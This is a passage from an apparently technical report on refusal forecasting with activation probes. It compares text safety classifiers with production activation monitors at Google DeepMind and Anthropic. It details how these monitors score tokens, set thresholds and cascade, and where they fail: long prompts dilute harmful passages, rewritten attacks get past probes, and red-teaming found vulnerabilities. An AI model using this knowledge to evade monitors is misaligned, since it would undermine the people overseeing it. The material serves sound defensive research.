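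Four of these collections had spare labelled examples. For each one, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues took a probe trained on the synthetic data and trained it further on a small sample from the new source, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. They repeated every run five times. They report in their summary that 32 labelled examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. If high-stakes and low-stakes scores followed bell curves of equal width, AUROCs of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97 would mean TPRs of 60%, 71% and 84% at a 5% FPR.

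Probes trained only on the new examples did much worse when there were few of them, so the developer should keep the old fitting prompts and add the new ones. The synthetic data helped even with 256 new examples.

Refusal forecasters may need more labels than these figures suggest. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their samples, but a service that refuses 2% of prompts would need about 800 prompts to yield 16 refusals and about 6,400 to yield 128. They also removed examples whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, whereas borderline prompts are often the ones a refusal forecaster most needs to get right. Their probes read every token of the conversation and had far more freedom to adapt than a difference-of-means probe at one token. The retraining results are AUROCs, so they don't show what FPR a threshold would have given after the update.

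A new direction puts the scores on a new scale, so the developer must reset the threshold and refit the probability curve on prompts not used to refit the direction. The test should include both old and new prompts, because the refitted direction could miss kinds of refusal that the old one detected, much as MTK missed other attacks on Mistral after Tehabsim and colleagues changed its reference prompts. Refitting also can't help if the activation at the end of the prompt doesn't indicate whether the model will refuse, as may happen when the model's written reasoning determines the outcome.

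## Comparison with safety classifiers that read text

Developers can also judge prompts and replies with a separate model that reads only the text. This classifier doesn't need the chat model's activations, so it works even with chat models available only through an API. Published comparisons with activation scores usually measure how well each method detects harmful prompts, and the method that does better may still forecast refusals poorly.

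### Three tools and the questions they answer

A prompt classifier labels the user's request as harmful or harmless, and it can run before the reply begins. A reply classifier labels the model's reply as harmful or harmless, and a refusal detector labels it as a refusal or not. Both need at least the opening of the reply.

Most current safety classifiers are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that verdict serves as the score. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced an open model that judges whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) reproduces WildGuard's standard instruction, which presents a prompt and a reply and asks all three questions. To use WildGuard only to classify prompts,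 that study left the reply blank and used only the answer about the request.

The table shows what each tool would report if it never made a mistake:

| | Prompt classifier | Reply classifier | Refusal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt, model refuses** | Flags the prompt, which is also the right refusal forecast | Raises no flag, and doesn't show that the model refused | Reports a refusal |
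| **Harmful prompt, model answers** | Flags the prompt, which is the wrong refusal forecast | Flags the reply if its content is harmful | Reports no refusal, and is silent about harm |
| **Harmless prompt, model refuses** | Raises no flag, which is the wrong refusal forecast | Raises no flag, and doesn't show that the model refused | Reports a refusal |
| **Harmless prompt, model answers** | Raises no flag, which is also the right refusal forecast | Raises no flag | Reports no refusal |

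Even a perfect prompt classifier can forecast refusals poorly. On Chang and colleagues' 800 test prompts, for example, such a classifier would flag 96% of the prompts that Llama-3.2-3B refused, but also 39% of those the model answered.

A refusal detector is more accurate than any forecast because it reads the finished reply, but it runs too late to replace one. If a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a 300-token reply takes six seconds, and the detector can't save any of that time. Its proper role is to supply the refusal labels for fitting and testing a forecast. An intermediate option is to generate ten tokens, which takes 0.2 seconds, and run the detector on those. If a model opens nearly all its refusals with stock phrases, this may work better than a projection with little added delay, though some replies open like refusals and then answer.

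### What a fair comparison requires

The developer should test the refusal forecast and the text classifier on the same prompts and against the same labels, which are the target model's own refusals. An off-the-shelf prompt classifier has learned to recognise harm, so comparing it directly with a refusal projection mostly measures the difference between harm and refusal. The developer should also fit the text-based forecast to refusal labels on the same fitting set, for example with a logistic regression that takes the classifier's score and some features of the prompt as inputs. The test prompts should be new to both tools, which is hard to guarantee for a classifier trained on large public collections.

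Thresholds for the refusal forecast and the text classifier should come from the same set of answered prompts, and the two should be compared by their true positive rates at equal false positive rates on test prompts. A classifier's default verdict also implies a threshold, but its developer chose that threshold for other purposes.

The projection and a text classifier differ in memory and computation as well as delay. The projection adds a dot product to a pass that the target model makes anyway. A text classifier needs its own pass through several billion parameters. It may delay the reply very little if it runs alongside the target model, but it then takes up a second processor. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a guardrail that reads activations from just before the first token of the reply. It has 13.9 million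 parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama Guard 3.

### Detecting harmful prompts at equal false-positive rates

Llorente-Saguer ran three text classifiers and two activation scores on the same 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. The text classifiers were WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The activation scores were Latent Guard and the direction optimised for AUROC, averaged over 12 small models. All figures are for detecting harmful prompts. The ranges cover three sources of harmful prompts, and the harmless prompts were either everyday instructions from Alpaca or alarming-sounding questions from XSTest.

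| Classifier | AUROC for harm | TPR at 1% FPR for harm | The same against Alpaca only | The same against XSTest only | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.975–0.992 | 50 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.944–0.985 | 0.869–0.925 | 74 ms |
| Fitted direction | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.596–0.867 | 0.769–0.941 | 26 ms alone, 4 ms within an existing pass |
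| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 | 0.491–0.757 | 0.310–0.605 | 16 ms alone |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.800–0.954 | 0.145–0.305 | 90 ms |

At a 1% FPR, WildGuard would miss about 3 of the 670 harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 about 46, the direction about 136 and ShieldGemma about 466. ShieldGemma separates harmful requests from everyday instructions well. It would miss so many here because it gives high scores to many harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words, which raises the threshold for the whole set.

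This benchmark meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison. All five tools scored the same prompts for harm, and their TPRs are compared at the same FPR. But each threshold was set on the test prompts, and the latencies were measured on a desktop graphics card for the text classifiers and a slower laptop card for the direction.

Differences in fitting data could favour either method. The direction was fitted on only 200 labelled prompts, whereas the text classifiers were trained on large safety datasets. But 870 of the 1,420 test prompts came from AdvBench and Alpaca, which also supplied the direction's fitting prompts. On harmful requests from HarmBench, which was not used to fit the direction, the direction's TPR against Alpaca was 0.596, compared with 0.944 for Llama Guard 3.

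The gap also depends on where the developer reads the activations. The direction in the table pools activations over the bare prompt. In the four chat models, reading the last template token worked better. With that token, the direction's mean AUROC was 0.993, close to Llama Guard 3, and its TPR in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.960. A direction in a model with about a billion parameters can therefore perform about as well as an 8-billion-parameter text classifier if the reading position is well chosen, at least on short English prompts without jailbreaks. WildGuard still did better than the directions in all four models.

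### Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3

In that benchmark, Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard easily. Zhao and colleagues, who built Latent Guard, reached the opposite result on prompts that their three chat models had handled wrongly:

| Chat model | Harm detector | Correct on harmless prompts the model refused | Correct on harmful prompts the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 84.4% | 45.5% |
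| Llama-2-7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent Guard | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Latent Guard | 91.6% | 54.6% |

On the two Llama models, Latent Guard flagged more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Llama Guard 3, so the choice of threshold can't explain those results. On Qwen2, it caught slightly fewer harmful prompts but raised far fewer false alarms (8% against 50%). However, the percentages for refused harmless prompts may be based on very few cases. The Llama-3 percentages are consistent with a sample of 14 prompts, and the Qwen2 percentages with a sample of 12.

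The rankings probably differ mainly because the studies chose prompts differently. Llorente-Saguer included prompts regardless of how any chat model responded to them, and most of the harmful ones were blunt requests that are easy for a text classifier to detect. Zhao and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the chat model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They took most of the answered harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, some of which Llama Guard 3 may not have been trained to flag. Llama Guard 3 is also a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, so it may mistake some of the same harmless prompts for dangerous ones as Llama-3 does.

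Latent Guard also had an advantage because its reference prompts included harmless prompts from XSTest and harmful ones from Sorry-Bench, the same collections that supplied the test cases. On messages from real users in ToxicChat, the ranking reversed. Llama Guard 3 correctly passed 92.6% of safe messages and caught 47.2% of unsafe ones. Latent Guard did worse on both measures with Qwen2 (80.1% and 34.0%) and Llama-3 (83.5% and 31.7%), and with Llama-2 it flagged almost two thirds of the safe messages.

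In another test, on OpenAI's moderation dataset, Latent Guard with Qwen2 caught between 20% and 51% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of harmful examples from the same dataset, such as 50 sexual texts, it caught 83% to 95%. The added examples could also have raised the false alarm rate, which these figures don't measure. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Llama Guard 3 may be unfair, since Meta trained that model on a much larger and broader dataset.

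Finally, the two studies set their thresholds differently. The accuracies in the table use Latent Guard's default cut-off of zero, where it wrongly flagged 21.5% of the harmless prompts that Llama-3 had refused. A score can be accurate at such a cut-off and still detect few harmful prompts when the false-positive rate is limited to 1%.

If a harmful verdict in the table counts as a forecast that Llama-3 will refuse, Llama Guard 3 would predict refusal for 50% of the refused prompts and 37.3% of the answered ones. Latent Guard would do worse than guessing on these prompts because it detects harm well. It would predict refusal for 21.5% of the refused prompts and 59.3% of the answered ones.

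### Classifiers that judge the reply

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared newer text classifiers on all three questions, using nine collections of prompts and replies. Their measure was F1, which combines precision and TPR, here in per cent and averaged over collections in proportion to their size. A selection of the results:

| Classifier | F1, harmful request | F1, refusal | F1, harmful reply | Latency |
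|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 68.8 | – | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 65.5 | – | 64.4 | 62 ms |
| WildGuard, 7B | 77.8 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 74 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict | 76.5 | 90.7 | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, loose | 83.7 | 90.7 | 79.1 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 81.0 | 89.9 | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD, 8B | 82.8 | 90.3 | 81.6 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner generates about 270 tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues built REALGUARD, which replaces the written reasoning with a few internal steps and is about 14 times as fast. All the classifiers in this selection that detect refusals have an F1 of about 90 on that task. In the two years after WildGuard, refusal detection improved by about one point, and harm detection by more. Recognising a refusal seems easier than judging harm, but the comparison is rough because F1 also depends on how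 common each label is in the test data.

WildGuard's F1 of 77.8 for harmful requests is much lower than its AUROC of 0.998 in the previous benchmark would suggest. A TPR of 99.6% at a 1% FPR would give an F1 of about 99 on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The nine collections include real users' messages and moderation data, where harm is harder to define, so near-perfect scores on blunt requests are weak evidence of performance on such traffic.

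The F1 scores use each classifier's own verdicts and are not measured at a common FPR, so they depend partly on how those verdicts are decided. Switching from a strict to a loose rule for turning Qwen3Guard's labels into yes and no raises its F1 for requests by seven points and lowers its F1 for replies by two. The latency ranking also differs from Llorente-Saguer's, where WildGuard was faster than Llama Guard 3. Here WildGuard wrote about 21 tokens to answer all three questions, and Llama Guard 3 wrote about three. A developer should therefore time the exact task on the service's own hardware.

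An F1 of 90 is also too low to use a classifier's refusal labels without checking them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that WildGuard agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.5% of replies to the 450 prompts in XSTest. Phrase matching agreed with WildGuard on only 83.6%. The annotators often disagreed among themselves when a model asked for clarification, admitted a limitation before helping in part, or corrected a false premise. WildGuard counted such replies as refusals. XSTest is a hard case, but as the section on labels showed, even a 5% error rate can ruin the TPR at a 1% FPR.

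Reply classifiers can also confuse the reply with the request. They usually receive both, so a harmful request may lead them to flag a perfectly safe refusal. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a classifier called LLaDA-Guard to reduce this problem. It hides words of the text under judgement and estimates how well it can reconstruct them if told that the text is unsafe, and how well if told that it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

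$$s=\ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})-\ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{safe}).$$

For a reply, both terms also take the prompt as given, so the score depends on the reply's own words.

Lek and colleagues report expected calibration errors, measured against harm labels, of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Both are too large to use the probabilities without correction. The formula that turns LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability also assumes that half of all texts are unsafe, so it needs the same base-rate correction as a probe fitted on balanced data. In an illustration with a harmless XSTest prompt, the older style of classifier assigned a high probability of harm as soon as the words "credit card details" appeared, and moving those words could reverse the classification. Chat models refuse some harmless prompts for similar reasons, so a classifier's false alarms may coincide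 with unwanted refusals, which would make the classifier slightly better at forecasting refusals than its design suggests.

### Two cheap baselines for a refusal forecast

The text-only baseline described earlier is a text classifier trained on refusal labels instead of harm labels. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built one for an early version of ChatGPT, whose activations they could not read. They labelled its replies to 1,706 prompts by hand and trained a classifier to recognise refusals in replies. They then used that classifier to label the replies to 10,000 questions from the website Quora, and trained a second classifier to predict these labels from the question alone. BERT, a small, older language model, did best at both tasks, with 96.5% accuracy at recognising refusals in replies but only 75.9% at predicting them from questions.

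The second figure, BERT's accuracy, is only seven points higher than the accuracy of always predicting that ChatGPT would answer. The 985 test questions came from a sample of 400 sincere questions and 600 insincere ones, which were written to shock or to make a point. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, so always predicting an answer would have been right about 69% of the time. A logistic regression on word counts reached 73.9%.

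Part of the difficulty is that a small change in wording can change whether a model refuses. ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about women but told one about men. A text classifier has to learn such distinctions from examples, whereas the target model's activations may already reflect them. The labels were also broad. Reuter and Schulze counted a reply as a refusal if it redirected the question, contradicted the question's premise or disclaimed its own answer. These results are old, and a modern language model given the same labels would probably do better.

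The other baseline uses the target model's own preferences for the first token of its reply. These are available as soon as the model has processed the prompt, and using them takes no training. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, define a refusal margin

$$G=\ln\sum_{t\in\mathcal R}e^{z_t}-\ln\sum_{t\in\mathcal C}e^{z_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the score (logit) that the model gives to token $t$ as its first. The set $\mathcal R$ holds refusal openers such as "I'm", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and $\mathcal C$ holds compliance openers such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". At temperature 1, $e^G$ is the odds that the first token comes from the refusal list and not the compliance list. A margin of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

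Foo and Lee checked the margin on 180 outputs of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech. The margin's sign agreed with the label from the full reply in 81% of cases, and in 97% of cases when the margin was above 3 or below −3. Sixty of the outputs came from runs with the refusal direction removed, which left many margins near zero and cut agreement to 70%. This implies agreement of about 87% on the other 120, which is the more relevant figure for a forecast. One language model labelled those 120 and another classifier labelled the 60, so part of the difference may come from the judges.

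The word lists suit this model unusually well. All 300 of its stored refusals began with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". A model that starts ordinary answers with "I'd be happy to help" would need other lists, and if a model writes out its reasoning first, its first token may indicate nothing about refusal. The zero point doesn't carry over between models either. On harmful speech, Ultravox had an average margin of 13.1 and refused 83% of requests, while Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.9 and refused all of them. A developer should therefore set a threshold on the margin and fit a probability curve to it, as with a projection.

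The margin is the harder baseline to beat because it comes from the same pass through the same model and uses every layer. The weak result for the single opener "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B suggests that activations may contain more information than the margin does. The comparison takes little enough compute to run on every test set.

### Choosing and combining the tools

A text-based prompt classifier is usually better for blocking harmful requests, because a refusal projection gives low scores to the harmful requests that the model would answer, which matter most. A reply classifier covers requests that look innocent but lead to harmful answers. A refusal detector is best for counting refusals in a log or labelling data, since the replies already exist. The projection is worth using when the decision has to come before the reply, provided it beats the text-only baseline and the first-token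 margin on refusal labels.

The tools are most useful together on prompts where one score is high and the other is low. A prompt with a high projection score and a low harm score may get an unwanted refusal, while one with a low projection score and a high harm score may get harmful compliance. The developer can generate replies only for these prompts, then check the first group with a refusal detector and the second with a reply classifier.

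An invented service with 10,000 prompts shows the saving. The model refuses 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and it answers 25 harmful prompts and 9,775 harmless ones. The projection catches 80% of refusals at a 5% FPR, as in the bell-curve example, and the prompt classifier catches 93% of harmful prompts at a 1% FPR, like Llama Guard 3 in the benchmark. If their errors are independent, the results are:

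| Signal | Prompts selected | Cases of interest among them |
|---|---|---|
| High projection score, no harm flag | 569 | 79 of the 100 unwanted refusals |
| Low projection score, harm flag | 134 | 22 of the 25 harmful prompts the model answers |

The developer could thus find most of both kinds of mistake with about 700 replies instead of 10,000. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same alarming words can raise both scores. A harmless prompt that the model refuses for its wording may also trigger the prompt classifier, which would remove it from the first group. The developer should therefore also generate replies for a random sample of the remaining prompts and count the mistakes among them.

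## Comparison with activation monitors used in deployment

AI companies run classifiers on their models' activations in live products, mainly to catch requests for dangerous help that the model might answer. These activation monitors are trained on harm labels, so the error rates in this section are for harm detection unless otherwise noted. Like a refusal projection, they require little compute. However, a projection reads one token at one layer before the reply starts, while a production monitor may score every token, combine several layers and keep scoring as the model writes.

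### From many token scores to one

Suppose a linear probe gives token $j$ the score $u_j=w\cdot h_j$, where $h_j$ is the activation at that token. A monitor that reads a whole prompt of $n$ tokens needs a rule for combining the scores. The simplest is mean pooling:

$$s_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j.$$

Another rule keeps a moving average, in which older tokens gradually lose influence, and takes its highest value:

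$$E_0=0,\qquad E_j=\alpha u_j+(1-\alpha)E_{j-1},\qquad s_{\text{moving}}=\max_j E_j.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a common choice, each new token counts as much as everything before it. A third rule averages the scores in every window of $m$ consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

$$s_{\text{rolling}}=\max_{t\ge m}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t}u_j.$$

In an invented ten-token prompt, tokens 5 to 7 form a harmful passage and score 3 each, while the other seven tokens score −1 each. The table compares this prompt with a 100-token prompt containing the same passage and with a harmless ten-token prompt in which a single token scores 5.

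| Prompt | Mean | Highest moving average | Highest rolling mean, three tokens | Highest single token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in 10 tokens | 0.20 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful passage in 100 tokens | −0.88 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless, one stray token | −0.40 | 2.0 | 1 | 5 |

With a threshold of zero, mean pooling flags the short harmful prompt but misses the long one, because 97 ordinary tokens outweigh the three harmful ones. The moving average and the rolling mean don't depend on how much ordinary text surrounds the harmful passage. They also smooth out the stray token that would make the harmless prompt rank first if the monitor used each prompt's highest single score.

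When a monitor takes a maximum, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens in a prompt, as it does with the number of prompts in a conversation. If every window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger the monitor 59% of the time. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold set on short prompts can still be far too low for long ones.

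### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompts, at a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were trained on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, but some test prompts were close to a million tokens long, such as ordinary coding requests that included entire code repositories.

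The probe that the researchers selected for further work is more elaborate than a direction. A small neural network transforms each token's activation and derives from it a value $v_j$ and a positive weight $a_j$. The probe then computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens,

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_jv_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j},$$

and takes the highest. It does this with ten sets of learned values and weights, known as attention heads. The weights let a few informative tokens dominate their window.

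To set the threshold $\tau$, the researchers minimised a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on the validation prompts:

$$L(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights were 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on hard benign cases, such as questions about past security breaches. Since the validation data consisted of short ordinary prompts and short attacks, one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of misses. Under the minimum-cost rule, the probe should therefore flag a prompt when its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts. Because the weights apply to error rates, a single miss can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, one miss would count about 100 times as much as one false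 alarm.

The researchers also deliberately took validation and test prompts from different sources. The ordinary prompts used for validation had nothing to do with coding, while the short ordinary prompts used for testing were all about coding. Long prompts appeared only in the test. This is a stricter check than the usual random split, which would have hidden the failures in this table:

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Misses, multi-turn attacks | Weighted test error |
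|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe, whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe, rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

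The mean linear probe caught most short attacks but missed 99% of the long ones, as expected from the dilution example. Using the highest moving average fixed the misses but raised false alarms on long ordinary prompts to 13.6%. The selected probe largely avoided both problems without training on any long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a slightly lower test error, 2.38%, but took 22 times as much compute to train.

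The linear probes may have had an unfair disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the training setup for larger probes. Across public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. But this disadvantage can't explain the 99% miss rate, since the same probe missed only 14% of short attacks.

The weighted test error can hide large failures, since it is not the share of prompts that a classifier gets wrong. The selected probe had an error of 2.64% but missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash also depends on the weights. The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. Under the original weights, the selected probe had a test error of 0.88%, lower than Flash's 1.32%. The probe's threshold could be adjusted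 to the weights, whereas Flash gave the same verdicts under both.

The error bars are wide. For each type of probe, the researchers trained 100 versions from random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The probes' 95% intervals estimate how much the test error would vary across repetitions of this procedure, while Flash's interval reflects only the limited number of test prompts. In simulated repetitions, the selected probe beat the mean linear probe every time, but it beat a design found by automated search only 51% of the time. Some test sets were also small. The miss rates for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, of which the selected probe missed 7 and Flash missed 14. That difference could easily be chance.

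### Calling a larger model only when needed

The Gemini researchers also combined the selected probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe's score $s$ is compared with two thresholds:

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s\le\tau_1\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s\ge\tau_2.\end{cases}$$

The search for good thresholds starts by sending every validation prompt to the language model. At each step, it returns some prompts to the probe, which labels either the lowest-scoring ones harmless or the highest-scoring ones harmful, whichever adds less error per call saved. The error may fall at first, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The search repeats this until the probe classifies every prompt, which shows the lowest error available for each number of language model calls.

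The best cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than either alone and called Flash on less than 10% of prompts (the paper gives 8% in one place and about 3% in another). The evidence that the cascade is far cheaper than Flash is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate, which is weak because most points on the paper's cost curve have overlapping intervals.

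*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) points out several problems with sending uncertain cases to a larger model. The probe's uncertainty doesn't show whether the larger model would correct it. If both are wrong about the same prompts, the extra calls don't improve the result, and if the larger model is wrong where the probe was right, replacing the probe's verdict makes the result worse. The probe can also be wrong with high confidence, and those cases are never sent to the larger model. The developer should therefore check, on held-out prompts, how often the larger model corrects the probe at each probe score.

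### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Anthropic handles escalation differently in the monitor that guards Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the monitor developed from an "exchange classifier", a language model that judges the prompt and reply together and repeats the judgement as the reply grows. This classifier was harder to get around than separate checks of prompts and replies, but cost 50% more to run. The researchers then looked for a cheap first stage and eventually used a linear probe.

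The probe joins the activations from all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes a score $z_t=W\cdot\psi_t+b$. During training, it averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens,

$$\bar z_t=\frac1{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k},$$

so that a single odd token can't condemn an exchange. In use, a moving average replaces the window, because it needs only one stored number between tokens.

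Training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates a difficulty for a monitor that scores every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences, but only one turns harmful later. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

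If an exchange had only two scores, −3 and 2, the first would get 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The probe can therefore give the opening of a harmful exchange a low score without much penalty and raise the score when the harmful part appears. A high score in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

The researchers tested which parts of the design mattered on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. With activations from all layers, about 1.4% of the attempts produced harmful content without a flag. Every version with fewer layers did worse. Among the training variants, the one without smoothing or weighting did worst, and restoring either one helped. The full probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned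 from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe and the external classifier also made more independent mistakes than two external classifiers did, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for these averages on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably had little effect on the result. The production system computes

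$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

for exchanges that the probe escalates. The probe's score thus still counts after escalation, which reduces the risk that a mistaken second stage overrules a correct first stage.

The researchers ran the system for a month on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which scored exchanges without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had refused everything it escalated, it would have refused about one exchange in 18. Because escalation only triggers a second check, the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks.

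### What the production figures show

The paper compares four systems on cost, refusals and red-teaming results. It counts a single attack as a serious vulnerability if the attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
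| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The main gain is in cost, which is about 40 times lower than for the exchange classifier and eight times lower than for the earlier cascade. A short calculation explains the eightfold saving. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ reaches the second stage, the average cost is

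$$c_1+q\,c_2.$$

In the earlier cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, for an average of $0.33c_2+0.10c_2=0.43c_2$ per exchange, where $c_2$ is the compute the second classifier uses on one exchange. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, for an average of about $0.055c_2$. Most of the reduction comes from replacing the first classifier, and only a little from escalating fewer exchanges.

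In the table, the exchange classifier and the earlier cascade both refused slightly less traffic than the system with the probe, which refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the baseline is the 0.38% that an earlier paper measured for the original system. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as the rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper counts all flagged traffic. This makes little practical difference, because if nearly all traffic is harmless, the FPR can't be much above 0.05%, and it is lower if some of the flags were correct.

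The system was hard to break, since people found only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries and about 1,700 hours of testing. That is the lowest rate per query in the table, but its 95% interval, from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, includes the previous generation's rate of 0.019. The test therefore can't establish that adding the probe made the system more robust.

A threshold can also give fewer alarms than planned when moved from one collection of real conversations to another, the opposite of what Tehabsim and colleagues found. Anthropic set the thresholds of its previous-generation system and its exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the two refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, respectively.

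### Other monitors in 2026

Both companies have used activation monitors beyond these experiments. Google DeepMind says its study informed probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the company relies on probe classifiers to monitor cyber misuse of that model. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes a two-stage system for Claude Opus 5 in which a probe screens all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a language model. Because NeuralTrust is describing another company's product, its account deserves less weight than one from Anthropic.

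Anthropic's documents also show that the definition of harm in such a system is a policy choice. For the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the safeguards match Fable 5's except that they now allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's decision therefore changed the label for such prompts from positive to negative, whereas a refusal label changes only when the model's behaviour changes.

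Developers also choose how many false alarms to tolerate. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company accepted a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber abilities, knowing that its classifiers would block some benign uses.

### What carries over to a refusal projection

A refusal forecast keeps the full compute advantage that activation monitors have over separate models. Projecting a 4,096-number activation takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per prompt. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model of that width takes about 377,000 operations per token, and that a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is 377 million operations for the probe and 8 trillion for the separate model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026)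 estimates that probes use roughly six orders of magnitude less compute than a separate language model. The exact ratio depends on the number of layers and the size of the comparison model, but in each case reading activations adds negligible computation compared with running a second model.

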